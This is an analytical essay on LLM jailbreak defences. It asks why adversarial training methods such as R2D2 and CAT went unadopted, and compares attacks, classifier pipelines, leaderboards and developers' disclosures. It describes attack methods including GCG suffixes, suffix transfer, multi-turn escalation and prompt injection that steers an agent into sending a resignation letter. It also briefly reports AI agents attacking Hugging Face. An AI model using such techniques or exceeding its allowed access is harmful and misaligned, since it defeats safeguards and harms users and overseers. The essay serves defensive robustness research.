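A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed input can cause more than a stated amount of error. Certificates rarely scale even to large image datasets, and language is harder still, so testers of language models have to rely on attacks, which give only a lower bound on the worst-case error. A weak attack gives a low bound, which makes a defence look good whether or not it works.

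In image research, most of the improvised defences of the past decade turned out to be flawed, often when someone ran a standard attack that predated them. Attacks tailored to individual defences have broken more than 50 published at leading machine-learning venues. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that language-model defences will get the same scrutiny, because breaking one takes much more compute and human effort and few researchers have an incentive to do it. If they are right, the lack of a published break is weak evidence that a defence is strong.

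Automated attacks on text are also weak. Against an image classifier, an attacker with no limits should always win because they can replace the whole picture, so a test in which they lose must contain a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check isn't available for language models, because automated attacks often fail even on models with no special defence, and people are still better at jailbreaking. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GCG broke the original Llama 3 on only 39 behaviours and PAIR on 30, although Best-of-N and inpainting broke it on nearly all. A paper that tested only GCG and PAIR would have started from a model that already seemed fairly safe.

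The original test of CAT had several of these weaknesses. It used only 40 HarmBench behaviours, so PAIR's 10% success rate against the trained Zephyr is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 24%. The training requests also came from HarmBench, so the model faced test requests in a familiar style. Xhonneux and colleagues did warn that the protection might not carry over to novel attacks, and suggested larger and more diverse training data as a remedy.

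Scoring adds more uncertainty. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which language models used as judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and a company can change a proprietary judge without notice. Benchmarks also mix different goals. HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a poor score may reflect a design choice rather than weak resistance to attack.

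They propose studying narrower problems, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to, where a program can detect the harm reliably. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret unless it receives a hidden key. The tester then knows that a winning input exists, so an attack that fails to find one is weak. More broadly, they want researchers to work on open models, run a broad set of well-documented attacks instead of only the newest, and compare results on shared leaderboards. Companies could help by giving academics access to versions of their models that don't change.

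They also raise the main objection to this plan. People discovered the past-tense and polite-wording failures by hand, and automated attacks on a narrow task would have missed them. A hidden key can measure how well an attack searches, but it can't show which ordinary phrasings a model has never learned to refuse. On the narrow-protection view, those phrasings are the main danger.

### How much protection carries over

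Defenders of the published methods can reply that some protection carries over to new attacks, and that a defence can be useful without stopping every attack.

The best new evidence that protection extends to new attacks is the Best-of-N column. CAT trains only on shifted embeddings, which nobody can type, but it cut that attack's success from 99% to zero on Llama 3 and from 98% to 11% on Qwen. Circuit breakers, which don't train on attacks, left it at 56% on Llama 3. The earlier GCG and AutoDAN results for CAT also support this. Protection seems to weaken gradually as attacks become less like the training attack. It was nearly complete for scrambled spelling and optimised suffixes, patchy for rewritten prompts, and close to absent for inpainting and attacks that build up slowly over a conversation.

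Partial protection can be valuable if a developer combines it with other safeguards. If a model refuses 80% of attacks and a filter catches 90% of the rest, only 2% get through. This assumes that the filter works as well on attacks that beat the model as on other attacks, but the small-model results suggest that it doesn't. PAIR and PAP, which were among the attacks that R2D2 handled worst, also got past the improbable-text filter. Combining two safeguards adds little protection if both fail on the same fluent prompts.

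The value of this protection also depends on how much an attacker gains from a single success. If each of ten unrelated methods works on a model 10% of the time, someone who tries all ten will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. That may be tolerable for insults, because most people will give up early, but it is much worse for instructions that cause harm once one person has them.

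Narrow protection is therefore a good reason not to rely on any single published algorithm, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a larger mixture. A company with its own supply of attacks could use CAT to harden the model around each one, much as DAT does with diffusion prompts. The loss of usefulness with each addition and the prospect of adding new attacks indefinitely would discourage it from doing so.

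### A test that could decide the matter

Existing comparisons can't show how far protection extends to new attacks, because the researchers who built a defence usually also chose the attacks used to test it. Wang and colleagues are an exception, but they altered R2D2's training attack and had no refusal-only control. Hu and colleagues retested other groups' models, but with an attack that favoured their own.

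A decisive test would train several versions of one base model on the same fixed set of harmful requests, one with ordinary refusal training and the others with CAT, latent adversarial training and DAT. The trainers would tune every version to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, so that none could appear safer just by refusing more. An outside team would then choose the attacks on the finished models without consulting the trainers. The attacks should include kinds that were not used to train any version, such as past-tense rewording, translation, multi-turn conversations and paid human attackers. A hidden key planted in each version would show whether the automated attacks were strong enough to be informative.

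The outside team would give every version the same attack budget and keep raising it until the success rates levelled off. It would report the results for each kind of attack and whether any attack had worked on each behaviour. Forty behaviours would be too few, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 20% success rate takes about 290 behaviours per version. HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would be enough.

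The view that protection does not extend to new attacks would be wrong if adversarially trained models clearly beat models with plain refusal training on unfamiliar attacks. A developer that had rejected adversarial training for this reason would then have made a mistake. If the adversarially trained models did no better on those attacks, the developer would have been right to look for new attacks instead of training harder against old ones.

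## The view that the attacks studied are the wrong ones

A defence that worked well against new attacks would still be of little use to a developer if nobody used those attacks against its product. On this view, R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training protect against attackers that companies running commercial chatbots rarely face. The attackers they do face use other methods, and safeguards outside the model's weights already stop many of them.

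### The attacker in the papers and the attackers outside

The published methods assume an attacker who has the model's weights, sends one message and works through a fixed list of harmful behaviours. A company that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights private. It mostly faces users who want help the model refuses to give, and outsiders who plant instructions in material the model will read for a user.

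| | Attacker in the training papers | User attempting a jailbreak | Outsider injecting a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and gradients | Sends messages, reads replies | Places text where the model will find it |
| Form | Odd-looking strings, or numerical changes that nobody can type | Mostly plain language | Instructions in web pages, files and emails |
| Length | One message | Many turns, with changes after each refusal | Anything the model reads during a task |
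| Goal | A reply to a request on a fixed list | Anything the model refuses | An action that the user didn't ask for |

Prompt injection differs most from the attacks the papers study because both the attacker's goal and the method are different. In the earlier planted-email example, the agent sends a letter of resignation. A request to send one isn't harmful in itself, so no list of harmful requests would include it. Training a model to refuse to help make a bomb doesn't teach it whose instructions to follow.

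Many shipped models still fail against hidden instructions. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan tests for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

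The contrast between odd strings and plain language is less sharp than it appears in the table. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and a co-inventor of GCG, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. These passages imitate the format of real instructions, so they are neither GCG gibberish nor ordinary English.

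### Attacks over many turns

Cisco's AI threat researchers measured how much the single-message assumption matters. They sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks to 15 closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, May 2026). In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could reframe a refused request, adopt a persona, split the request into pieces or escalate gradually.

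GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from the low single digits on single prompts to nearly 25% over several turns, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest single-prompt rates, also in the low single digits, but reached 11% to 16% over several turns. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88% with its reasoning mode off and roughly half that with it on.

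Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high single-prompt rate and the lowest multi-turn rate of all, about 8%. A multi-turn test is therefore not just a harder single-prompt test, and a developer can't predict one result from the other.

Cisco's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, because an attacker with several turns also sees the replies, adapts to them and gets more chances. The distinction matters little to a developer, since real users have all these advantages. The published methods train on single messages, the setting in which attacks on Claude and GPT-5.4 already failed more than nine times in ten. R2D2 had almost no effect on Crescendo, the multi-turn attack in the small-model tests by Wang and colleagues.

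This part of the objection applies more to the published algorithms than to the general idea. A developer could search for whole conversations that make the current model fail and train on those, although the search would take longer and a fixed harmful reply would be a less natural target for it.

### What the harmful requests are worth

A second complaint is about the list of requests. Mazeika and colleagues wanted HarmBench to include behaviours for which a language model would help an attacker more than a search engine could. Their example was making an illegal drug. A model that only explains how to make it adds little, because published chemistry papers already do so, but a model that reads several of those papers and picks the route easiest to carry out undetected adds much more.

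To check this, one of the researchers took 20 random behaviours from each of three datasets and spent 10 minutes trying to accomplish them with Google. The searcher succeeded on 55% of the behaviours from MaliciousInstruct and 50% of those from AdvBench, two earlier lists of harmful requests. None of the attempts succeeded on HarmBench's contextual behaviours, which come with background text that the request refers to.

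If those shares are typical, about half of the successful attacks on the older lists gave the attacker nothing they couldn't have found with a search engine. A defence that cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 90% to 10% could then prevent much less harm than those figures suggest. Mazeika and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviours, where the models' help would have added most, than on their other categories.

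The test used only one searcher and is too small to support precise figures. Ten successes out of 20 are compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%, and none out of 20 with a share of up to about 14%. The result for contextual behaviours also does not cover HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, which follow the pattern of AdvBench and make up half of its text behaviours. Many of those may be as easy to look up as AdvBench's.

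A request can still matter even if the answer is easy to find by searching. Mazeika and colleagues kept such behaviours in the benchmark because developers may not want their products to help with them. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone can hurt the company even if the insult was available elsewhere. The list of requests is also easy to replace, since R2D2 and CAT will train on any set of harmful requests and replies. Harder requests would take more work to write and check, but they wouldn't require a new algorithm.

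The scoring of attacks is beginning to reflect this concern. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a scheme for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks by severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. Business Standard lists its four factors:

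- capability gain, meaning what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks;
- capability scope, meaning how broad or powerful that capability is;
- ease of deployment, meaning how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice;
- ease of discovery, meaning how easily others can find and reproduce it.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework, with grades from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to SecurityBrief UK, the framework's score for capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak gives an attacker more help than is already publicly available. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test with Google.

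An attack success rate can rank two jailbreaks in the opposite order from a severity grade. Suppose one jailbreak works on 90% of a list of requests, most of which a search engine could answer, and another works on only 5% but produces working code for breaking into a hospital's network. The first has 18 times the success rate, but a developer would fix the second first. Suffix attacks still matter under the severity scheme, because once someone posts a suffix that works on many requests, anyone can paste it into a chat. The scheme is provisional, with public comments open until 21 December 2026, and covers only cybersecurity.

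### Defending a whole system

The papers on adversarial training measure whether a model resists attack by itself. A commercial developer has to protect a product, and the model is one component of it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, describe the usual arrangement as a pipeline. An input classifier reads the user's query and scores how harmful it looks. If the score is low enough, the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it. For a model $m$ and a query $q$, the pipeline returns

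$$p(m)(q)=\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q)<t_q \text{ and } f_r\big(m(q)\big)<t_r,\\ \text{an empty reply} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_q$ and $f_r$ are the input and output classifiers, and $t_q$ and $t_r$ are the scores at which they block.

An output classifier can block some of the harmful responses that adversarial training is meant to prevent. Suppose a suffix added to a prompt makes the model explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium. Adversarial training prevents this only if the model has learned to refuse despite the suffix. The output classifier reads only the explanation, which may look much the same whether the attacker used a suffix, a role play or a long conversation, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every kind of prompt.

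Classifiers also avoid some of the loss of usefulness described earlier. When neither classifier blocks, the user gets the reply the model would have given anyway, so the pipeline can't make the model worse at mathematics or duller in conversation. Developers can restrict the classifiers to a few catastrophic topics and adjust the thresholds without retraining the main model. Some classifiers don't need retraining either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes one that suits new or changing harms, where the policy has to adapt quickly, and harms with too few examples to train a reliable classifier.

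The best-known result comes from Anthropic, whose Constitutional Classifiers examine both prompts and replies. Business Standard reports that in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a set of prompts is easier to defend against than a person who studies each refusal and tries again.

Pipelines have drawbacks too. Developers have to run the classifiers on every query, whereas they run adversarial training once per model. Classifiers also refuse harmless requests. SecurityBrief UK reports that Claude Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin, so they can block a benign prompt when its safety isn't clear enough. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Attackers can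 also get through pipelines, especially by working on one component at a time.

Developers don't describe classifiers as a reason to neglect the model itself. A Frontier Model Forum report on the safeguards that its members use or study covers both changes to the model and measures around it, such as classifiers and user monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its ways of managing risk from training to deployment. Of these, only alignment is a property of the weights. Much of the document concerns OpenAI's own models misbehaving during research and internal use, rather than jailbreaks, but it follows the same principle of not depending on one barrier. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI concluded from its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that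 hosts AI models, that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models.

Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, gives the main argument against relying on the outer layers. She told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that "the base model sets the floor on what any production system can achieve". If she is right, classifiers make robust weights less valuable but not worthless.

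McKenzie and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, who had worked on latent adversarial training, write that, to public knowledge, major developers have not adopted adversarial training or related changes to the model's behaviour. They suggest that the reasons may be lost capabilities, including over-refusal, and complicated implementation. They don't suggest that the papers studied the wrong attacks, so their account fits the explanations based on usefulness and engineering difficulty better than this view.

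### Which public attacks shipped safeguards stop

If the objection is right, plain-language attacks should be the ones that still work against commercial products. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested this in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks include fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500.

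The researchers sent the attacks to four leading models through the companies' ordinary interfaces, with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. To save compute, they first tested every attack on 8 requests per domain and retested those that passed on 24 new ones. They then tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

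| Model | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. Two companies had safeguards that kept every attack in the collection from being universal, and two did not. The results for the first two companies apply only to these attacks and domains, which are the ones developers have worked hardest on. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found, but an error of that size can't explain the gap between hundreds of universal attacks and none.

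Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences, and they point to the classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and the layers that OpenAI deployed that July. Three of their five recommendations concern monitoring and filtering, and a fourth is to test combinations of attacks. The fifth does change the weights, by training models to put developers' instructions above users'. They do not recommend R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training.

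The leaderboard is evidence for layered defence, but it doesn't measure how much each layer contributes, because an attack stopped by a refusal learned in training can look the same from the outside as one blocked by a classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have used unpublished methods to make their models' weights more robust than their competitors'.

The leaderboard also leaves out the attacks at issue. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, whose text doesn't change in response to the target. They excluded methods that search against a live model, including GCG, because running them for every request would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. This weakens the objection, because although a developer whose product is still vulnerable to role play has little reason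 to worry about optimised strings, attacks found by search are among those that remain once it has dealt with role play.

### Where white-box attackers are real

Open-weight models are the clearest exception to this objection, because anyone can download one, compute gradients and run GCG on it, just as the attacker in the papers does. They can also run it without any classifiers, which removes any protection that isn't in the weights. Timm and colleagues, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write the harmful requests for their tests.

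The published methods would not protect such a model against its owner, who has the weights and can alter them, for instance by training the model to comply with harmful requests. None of the methods defends against that. The owner can also run embedding attacks larger than those used in training, which CAT and CAPO don't withstand.

The case is better for companies that host open-weight models for their own customers. Those customers can't alter the hosted weights, but an attacker among them can download an identical copy, use it to search for a suffix, and paste the suffix into the company's chat window. A small company may not have classifiers like Anthropic's to catch the resulting output. Kolter makes the related point that such companies want reasonable alignment built into the model by default. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed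 ones in Gray Swan's tests.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully remove the threat. Zou, Wang and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, found that suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed commercial chatbots. HarmBench therefore includes a version of GCG that transfers suffixes between models. The earlier tests showed that filters for improbable text catch many of these strings, so closed developers have a reason to guard against suffixes but not necessarily to train against them.

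Defenders of the published methods can also argue that the attacker in training should be stronger than the real one. The argument is valid if every attack available in practice was also available during training. Writing $\mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}$ and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}$ for the two sets of changes,

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \quad\text{if}\quad \mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}\subseteq\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}},$$

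because the worst case in a larger set is at least as bad as the worst case in any part of it. A model that withstands the stronger attacker then withstands the weaker one too.

The condition fails for the attackers in the table. The attacker in the papers has the gradients but can only add a suffix or shift the embeddings a little, while a real user without the gradients can rewrite the whole request and spread it over ten messages. Adversarial training helps against such a user only if the protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. R2D2's protection did so unevenly, and the inequality doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's GPT-Red reduces the mismatch by using a model that writes its attacks as text.

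The objection is therefore strongest for closed chat models with good classifiers. Their developers can reasonably prioritize conversations and high-severity requests over suffixes, at least until the simpler attacks stop working. The objection also applies to agents that read untrusted text, whether their weights are open or closed, because the published methods never trained on hidden instructions. It is weak for open-weight models, especially those that other companies host without their own safeguards.

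## The view that adoption is hidden

On this view, some developers may have used the published methods, or something close to them, and left them out of their documentation. The gap would then lie in what companies publish, whereas the explanations so far all assume that developers passed over adversarial training.

In the stronger version of this claim, frontier developers run CAT or latent adversarial training on the models they ship and don't disclose it. In the weaker version, they train on attacks they find against the current model with their own methods, and outsiders hear about it late or never. OpenAI has confirmed a case of the weaker version. The stronger version is harder to check. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that, to public knowledge, major developers had not adopted adversarial training, but that would be true even if a company were using CAT in secret.

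### Reasons to keep quiet

Developers normally keep their post-training secret. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI about its open models, noted that no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the model's post-training data. Outsiders therefore could not check how any of those 50 models had learned to refuse.

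The obvious motive for hiding adoption is competition. If a company found settings at which CAT protected a large model without making it refuse harmless requests, those settings would be valuable, because academic groups have looked for them on small models and mostly found trade-offs. A rival could copy them from a short description. This motive is an inference, since OpenAI's accounts of training against automated attackers don't mention rivals.

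*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an OpenAI blog post about the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, explains that the company's automated attacker has an advantage over real attackers because it can read the target model's reasoning, which outside users never see. The blog post announcing the work of Wallace and colleagues explains that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red, its attacking model, separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders don't get its skills. These are reasons to withhold reasoning traces and an attacking model, but not to hide that a company trains on attacks, which OpenAI announced in both posts.

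Knowing how a developer trained its model could still help an attacker a little. An attacker who knew that a model had trained only against suffixes would start with something else. But Wallace and colleagues published this kind of information themselves, writing that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks over several turns and on jailbreaks of the model's content rules. They also describe how it tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling expensive items for $0.50, and the company published this while it was still testing new safeguards for the machine. A developer this open about its weak spots seems unlikely to hide its use of CAT for fear of attackers.

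Developers also have a motive to publish. OpenAI presented GPT-Red as the largest documented safety training run, and it clearly wanted credit for it. If CAT had made a flagship model much harder to break, the company that shipped it would have had a similar reason to say so. The motive is weaker for a method that helped only a little, and a company might leave such a method out of its documents without meaning to hide it.

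### OpenAI's undisclosed months

The best-dated case of late disclosure is OpenAI's. When the company announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026, Wallace and colleagues revealed that it had been training production models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red "as early as GPT-5.2". GPT-5.1 had gone through substantial robustness training, but without attacks from strong automated red-teamers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so it described the practice six and a half to seven and a half months after releasing a model trained this way, and longer after the training itself.

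The starting point isn't certain. OpenAI's blog post on the work of Wallace and colleagues gives GPT-5.3 as the first production model trained this way, which would shorten the delay to about five months, since GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026. However, the paper names GPT-5.2 in two places. Both accounts describe the work as having taken place "over the last six months", which fits the blog post better, because GPT-5.2 was released in December and must have finished training more than six months before mid-July. The accounts could both be right if OpenAI tried the attacks on a small scale for GPT-5.2 and used them regularly from GPT-5.3 on, but neither account says so.

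OpenAI had already revealed part of this. Its post on Atlas appeared on 22 December 2025 and told readers that:

- the company had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections;
- it was continuously training its agents against this attacker;
- a new adversarially trained version of the browser agent was already running for all Atlas users.

The post didn't mention GPT-5.2 or any other general-purpose model. A careful reader at the end of 2025 would have known that OpenAI had applied the general idea of adversarial training to one product, but not that the same kind of training had reached, or was about to reach, the main GPT-5 models. OpenAI disclosed its use of this training in its browser agent almost at once, and in its flagship models after five to seven months.

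Even the July account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to reproduce the training. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure. They also don't say how many attacks were used to train GPT-5.6 or what share of its training those attacks made up.

Their paper also bears on the stronger version of the claim. Its short history of adversarial training goes from image classifiers in 2014 and 2017 straight to supervised and reinforcement learning on language models. It cites the image work of Mądry and colleagues and many automated attacks, but none of the papers that introduced R2D2, CAT or targeted latent adversarial training. To test how much self-play helped, the researchers compared it with two versions of an attacker that doesn't learn, not with CAT. They discuss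 searches for adversarial suffixes only as attacks, and complain that these often need white-box access and many queries and transfer poorly. If OpenAI had been using the academic algorithms, this paper would have been a natural place to mention them or compare against them. The omission doesn't rule out secret use, but it makes secret use look less likely, at least at OpenAI.

A missing mention can be weak evidence that a developer didn't use adversarial training. Developers publish a system card with each major release to describe its safety tests. Three weeks after the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions of the model. It covers data and training in one general paragraph. The paragraph lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, then describes how OpenAI filters the data. The card mentions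 neither GPT-Red nor adversarial training. Someone who took that paragraph as complete would conclude that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 without attacks, but the company had announced that it trained the July versions with them.

The test scores in the card wouldn't have revealed the training either. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of known prompt injections hidden in connected apps, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant. By either of OpenAI's dates, every model in that comparison came after the company had begun training on automated attacks, so the table has no earlier model to compare them with. The difference appears only in the GPT-Red paper, where resistance to one difficult type of attack, in which text controlled by the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

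OpenAI reports no such jump in resistance to jailbreaks, the problem that the academic methods address. The updated models performed about as well as their recent predecessors in multi-turn attacks run without the product's outer safeguards, though OpenAI warns that these results are provisional. They give no sign of an unannounced breakthrough in jailbreak training.

### Developers that publish their recipes

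If secrecy explained the whole gap, the academic algorithms should appear in models whose developers disclose their training methods. The Allen Institute is a good test case because it publishes its training data, code and settings along with its models.

Tülu 3, from November 2024, post-trains Meta's Llama 3.1 models in three stages, using supervised learning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. None of the stages includes a search for inputs that make the current model fail. Protection against jailbreaks comes from fixed collections of prompts paired with suitable replies.

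*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced one of these collections, WildJailbreak. Its disguised prompts combine jailbreak tactics taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. The collection also contains plain requests, and both kinds include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Training on harmless requests written like jailbreaks teaches the model to judge what someone wants instead of how they phrase it, a distinction that R2D2 failed to learn. After training on the full collection, an older Tülu model with 7 billion weights complied with 1.7% of the harmful disguised prompts in a test set of the same kind and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. The test and training prompts came from the same source, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The model refused 86.8% of a separate set of jailbreak prompts.

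The Allen Institute used the collection again in Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 for the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and had DeepSeek R1 write new replies. The next table gives the number of safety prompts in each recipe. WildGuardMix also mixes direct and disguised prompts. CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, for example because they are incomplete or impossible.

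| Prompts | Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu 3, preference | Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised | Olmo 3 Think, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 26,356 | 40,002 | 5,616 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 26,356 | 36,673 | 5,338 |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,983 | 9,549 | 927 |
| All prompts in the stage | 939,344 | 425,145 | 2,253,916 | 200,000 |
| Safety share | 11.8% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

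(The preference column for Tülu 3 counts a pool from which the 8- and 70-billion-weight models drew slightly different selections.)

Many of these prompts are harmless or undisguised, so the share of actual attacks is smaller than the figure in the bottom row. All of WildJailbreak makes up only 1.8% of Olmo 3's supervised mix. A company that summarises its training data in one paragraph would have little reason to mention such a small ingredient, whether or not it wanted to keep it secret.

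When the Allen Institute trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 without its small share of safety data, the average safety score after the supervised stage dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. *Tulu 3* also credits harmless prompts included as a contrast, such as those in CoCoNot, with helping to prevent over-refusal. A developer that gets this much from a fixed dataset may see little need to search for attacks during training, particularly if its safety tests resemble the data.

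Compute can't have been the obstacle for the smaller Tülu 3 model. Its supervised stage used 192 GPU-hours (32 H100s for 6 hours). On older hardware and models of similar size, CAT took less than one GPU-hour and latent adversarial training less than three, so either would have added under 2% to that stage. Both methods were public before Tülu 3 came out. The developers may simply have preferred what was familiar, since they built on their own earlier safety datasets and already knew how those behaved.

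The published scores also suggest that adversarial training might have been useful near the end of training. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 93.1 after supervised learning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 94.4 to 88.3. Later training on other skills seems to have removed some of the protection, and methods such as CAT can be applied to a nearly finished model.

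Olmo 3's preference stage did even less to teach refusal directly. For every prompt, including those from WildJailbreak, the preferred reply came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much weaker model. The pairs therefore contrast strong and weak reasoning, not necessarily safe and harmful replies.

The Olmo 3 results show that it is risky to infer hidden training from a score. The 32-billion-weight Think model scored 68.8 for safety at its first release and 83.6 in version 3.1, an increase that might lead an outsider to suspect new safety training. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers had only continued reinforcement learning on the same data, from 750 steps to 2,300. That data covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

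Meta used attack data in a different part of the system. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Prompt Guard, a filter with 86 million weights that Meta trained to recognise jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, and released for developers to place in front of a chat model. Protection was again weaker on less familiar attacks. The filter caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same source as its training data, 97.5% from a different English source, and 71.4% of a separate set of indirect injections. Because Prompt Guard is a separate model, it is not evidence of how Meta trained Llama 3 itself.

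The table sorts the documented cases by the three things that a developer can adopt from research on adversarial training.

| Released model | Published algorithm | General idea | Attack data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | not in the recipe | not in the recipe | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix |
| Olmo 3 Think | not in the recipe | not in the recipe | the same prompts, with new replies |
| Prompt Guard, the Llama 3 prompt filter | not described | not described | jailbreaks and prompt injections |
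| GPT-5.6 | not described | yes, attacks from GPT-Red | yes, from the same source |

The rows for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are evidence against secrecy as a full explanation, because their developer published its recipes and still left out the academic algorithms. But they are close to a single observation, since the same institute made both models and reused prompts from the first in the second. The institute also doesn't run a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, as OpenAI does, so a jailbreak does it less harm and it may have had less reason to try more difficult methods.

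### Where ordinary wording hides the difference

A developer can also report its training truthfully and still leave readers unsure what it did. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), for example, describes an automated search for jailbreak prompts that vary in topic and style. One language model judges which of two prompts draws the more harmful reply from the target model, and the search keeps that prompt. A developer that reports using this method may have run the search once and added the saved prompts to its training set, using the method only as a source of attack data.

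*MART* (2023) describes a repeated process that starts from about 2,400 hand-written prompts. In each round, an attacking model learns to write new prompts that get past the target model, and the target model learns to handle them. This applies the general idea of adversarial training, and it was public several months before R2D2.

A company could describe either method as training on "synthetic adversarial prompts generated by a language model". The term "adversarial training" is also ambiguous, because Wallace and colleagues apply it to training on limited collections of attacks as well. Some apparent adoption may therefore involve only attack data, and some companies that simply mention red-teaming data may use a training loop as thorough as MART's.

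### How much weight silence can bear

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a missing mention. Let "used" mean that a developer used a given method on a released model, and "silent" mean that its documents don't mention it:

$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{not used}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{not used})}\times\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{used})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{not used})}.$$

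Developers seldom list methods they didn't use, so the last denominator is close to 1. The ratio therefore depends mainly on how often a developer that used the method would fail to mention it.

Suppose an observer initially gives a 50% probability that a developer uses a method. If a secretive developer that used the method would omit it from its documentation 90% of the time, silence lowers that probability only to 47%. If a developer that publishes its full recipe would omit it 5% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 5%. The omission rates are invented, but the GPT-5.6 card suggests that the first is plausible. The absence of CAT from a closed model's system card is therefore almost no evidence that the developer didn't use it, while its absence from the Tülu 3 recipe is strong evidence that Tülu 3 was trained without it.

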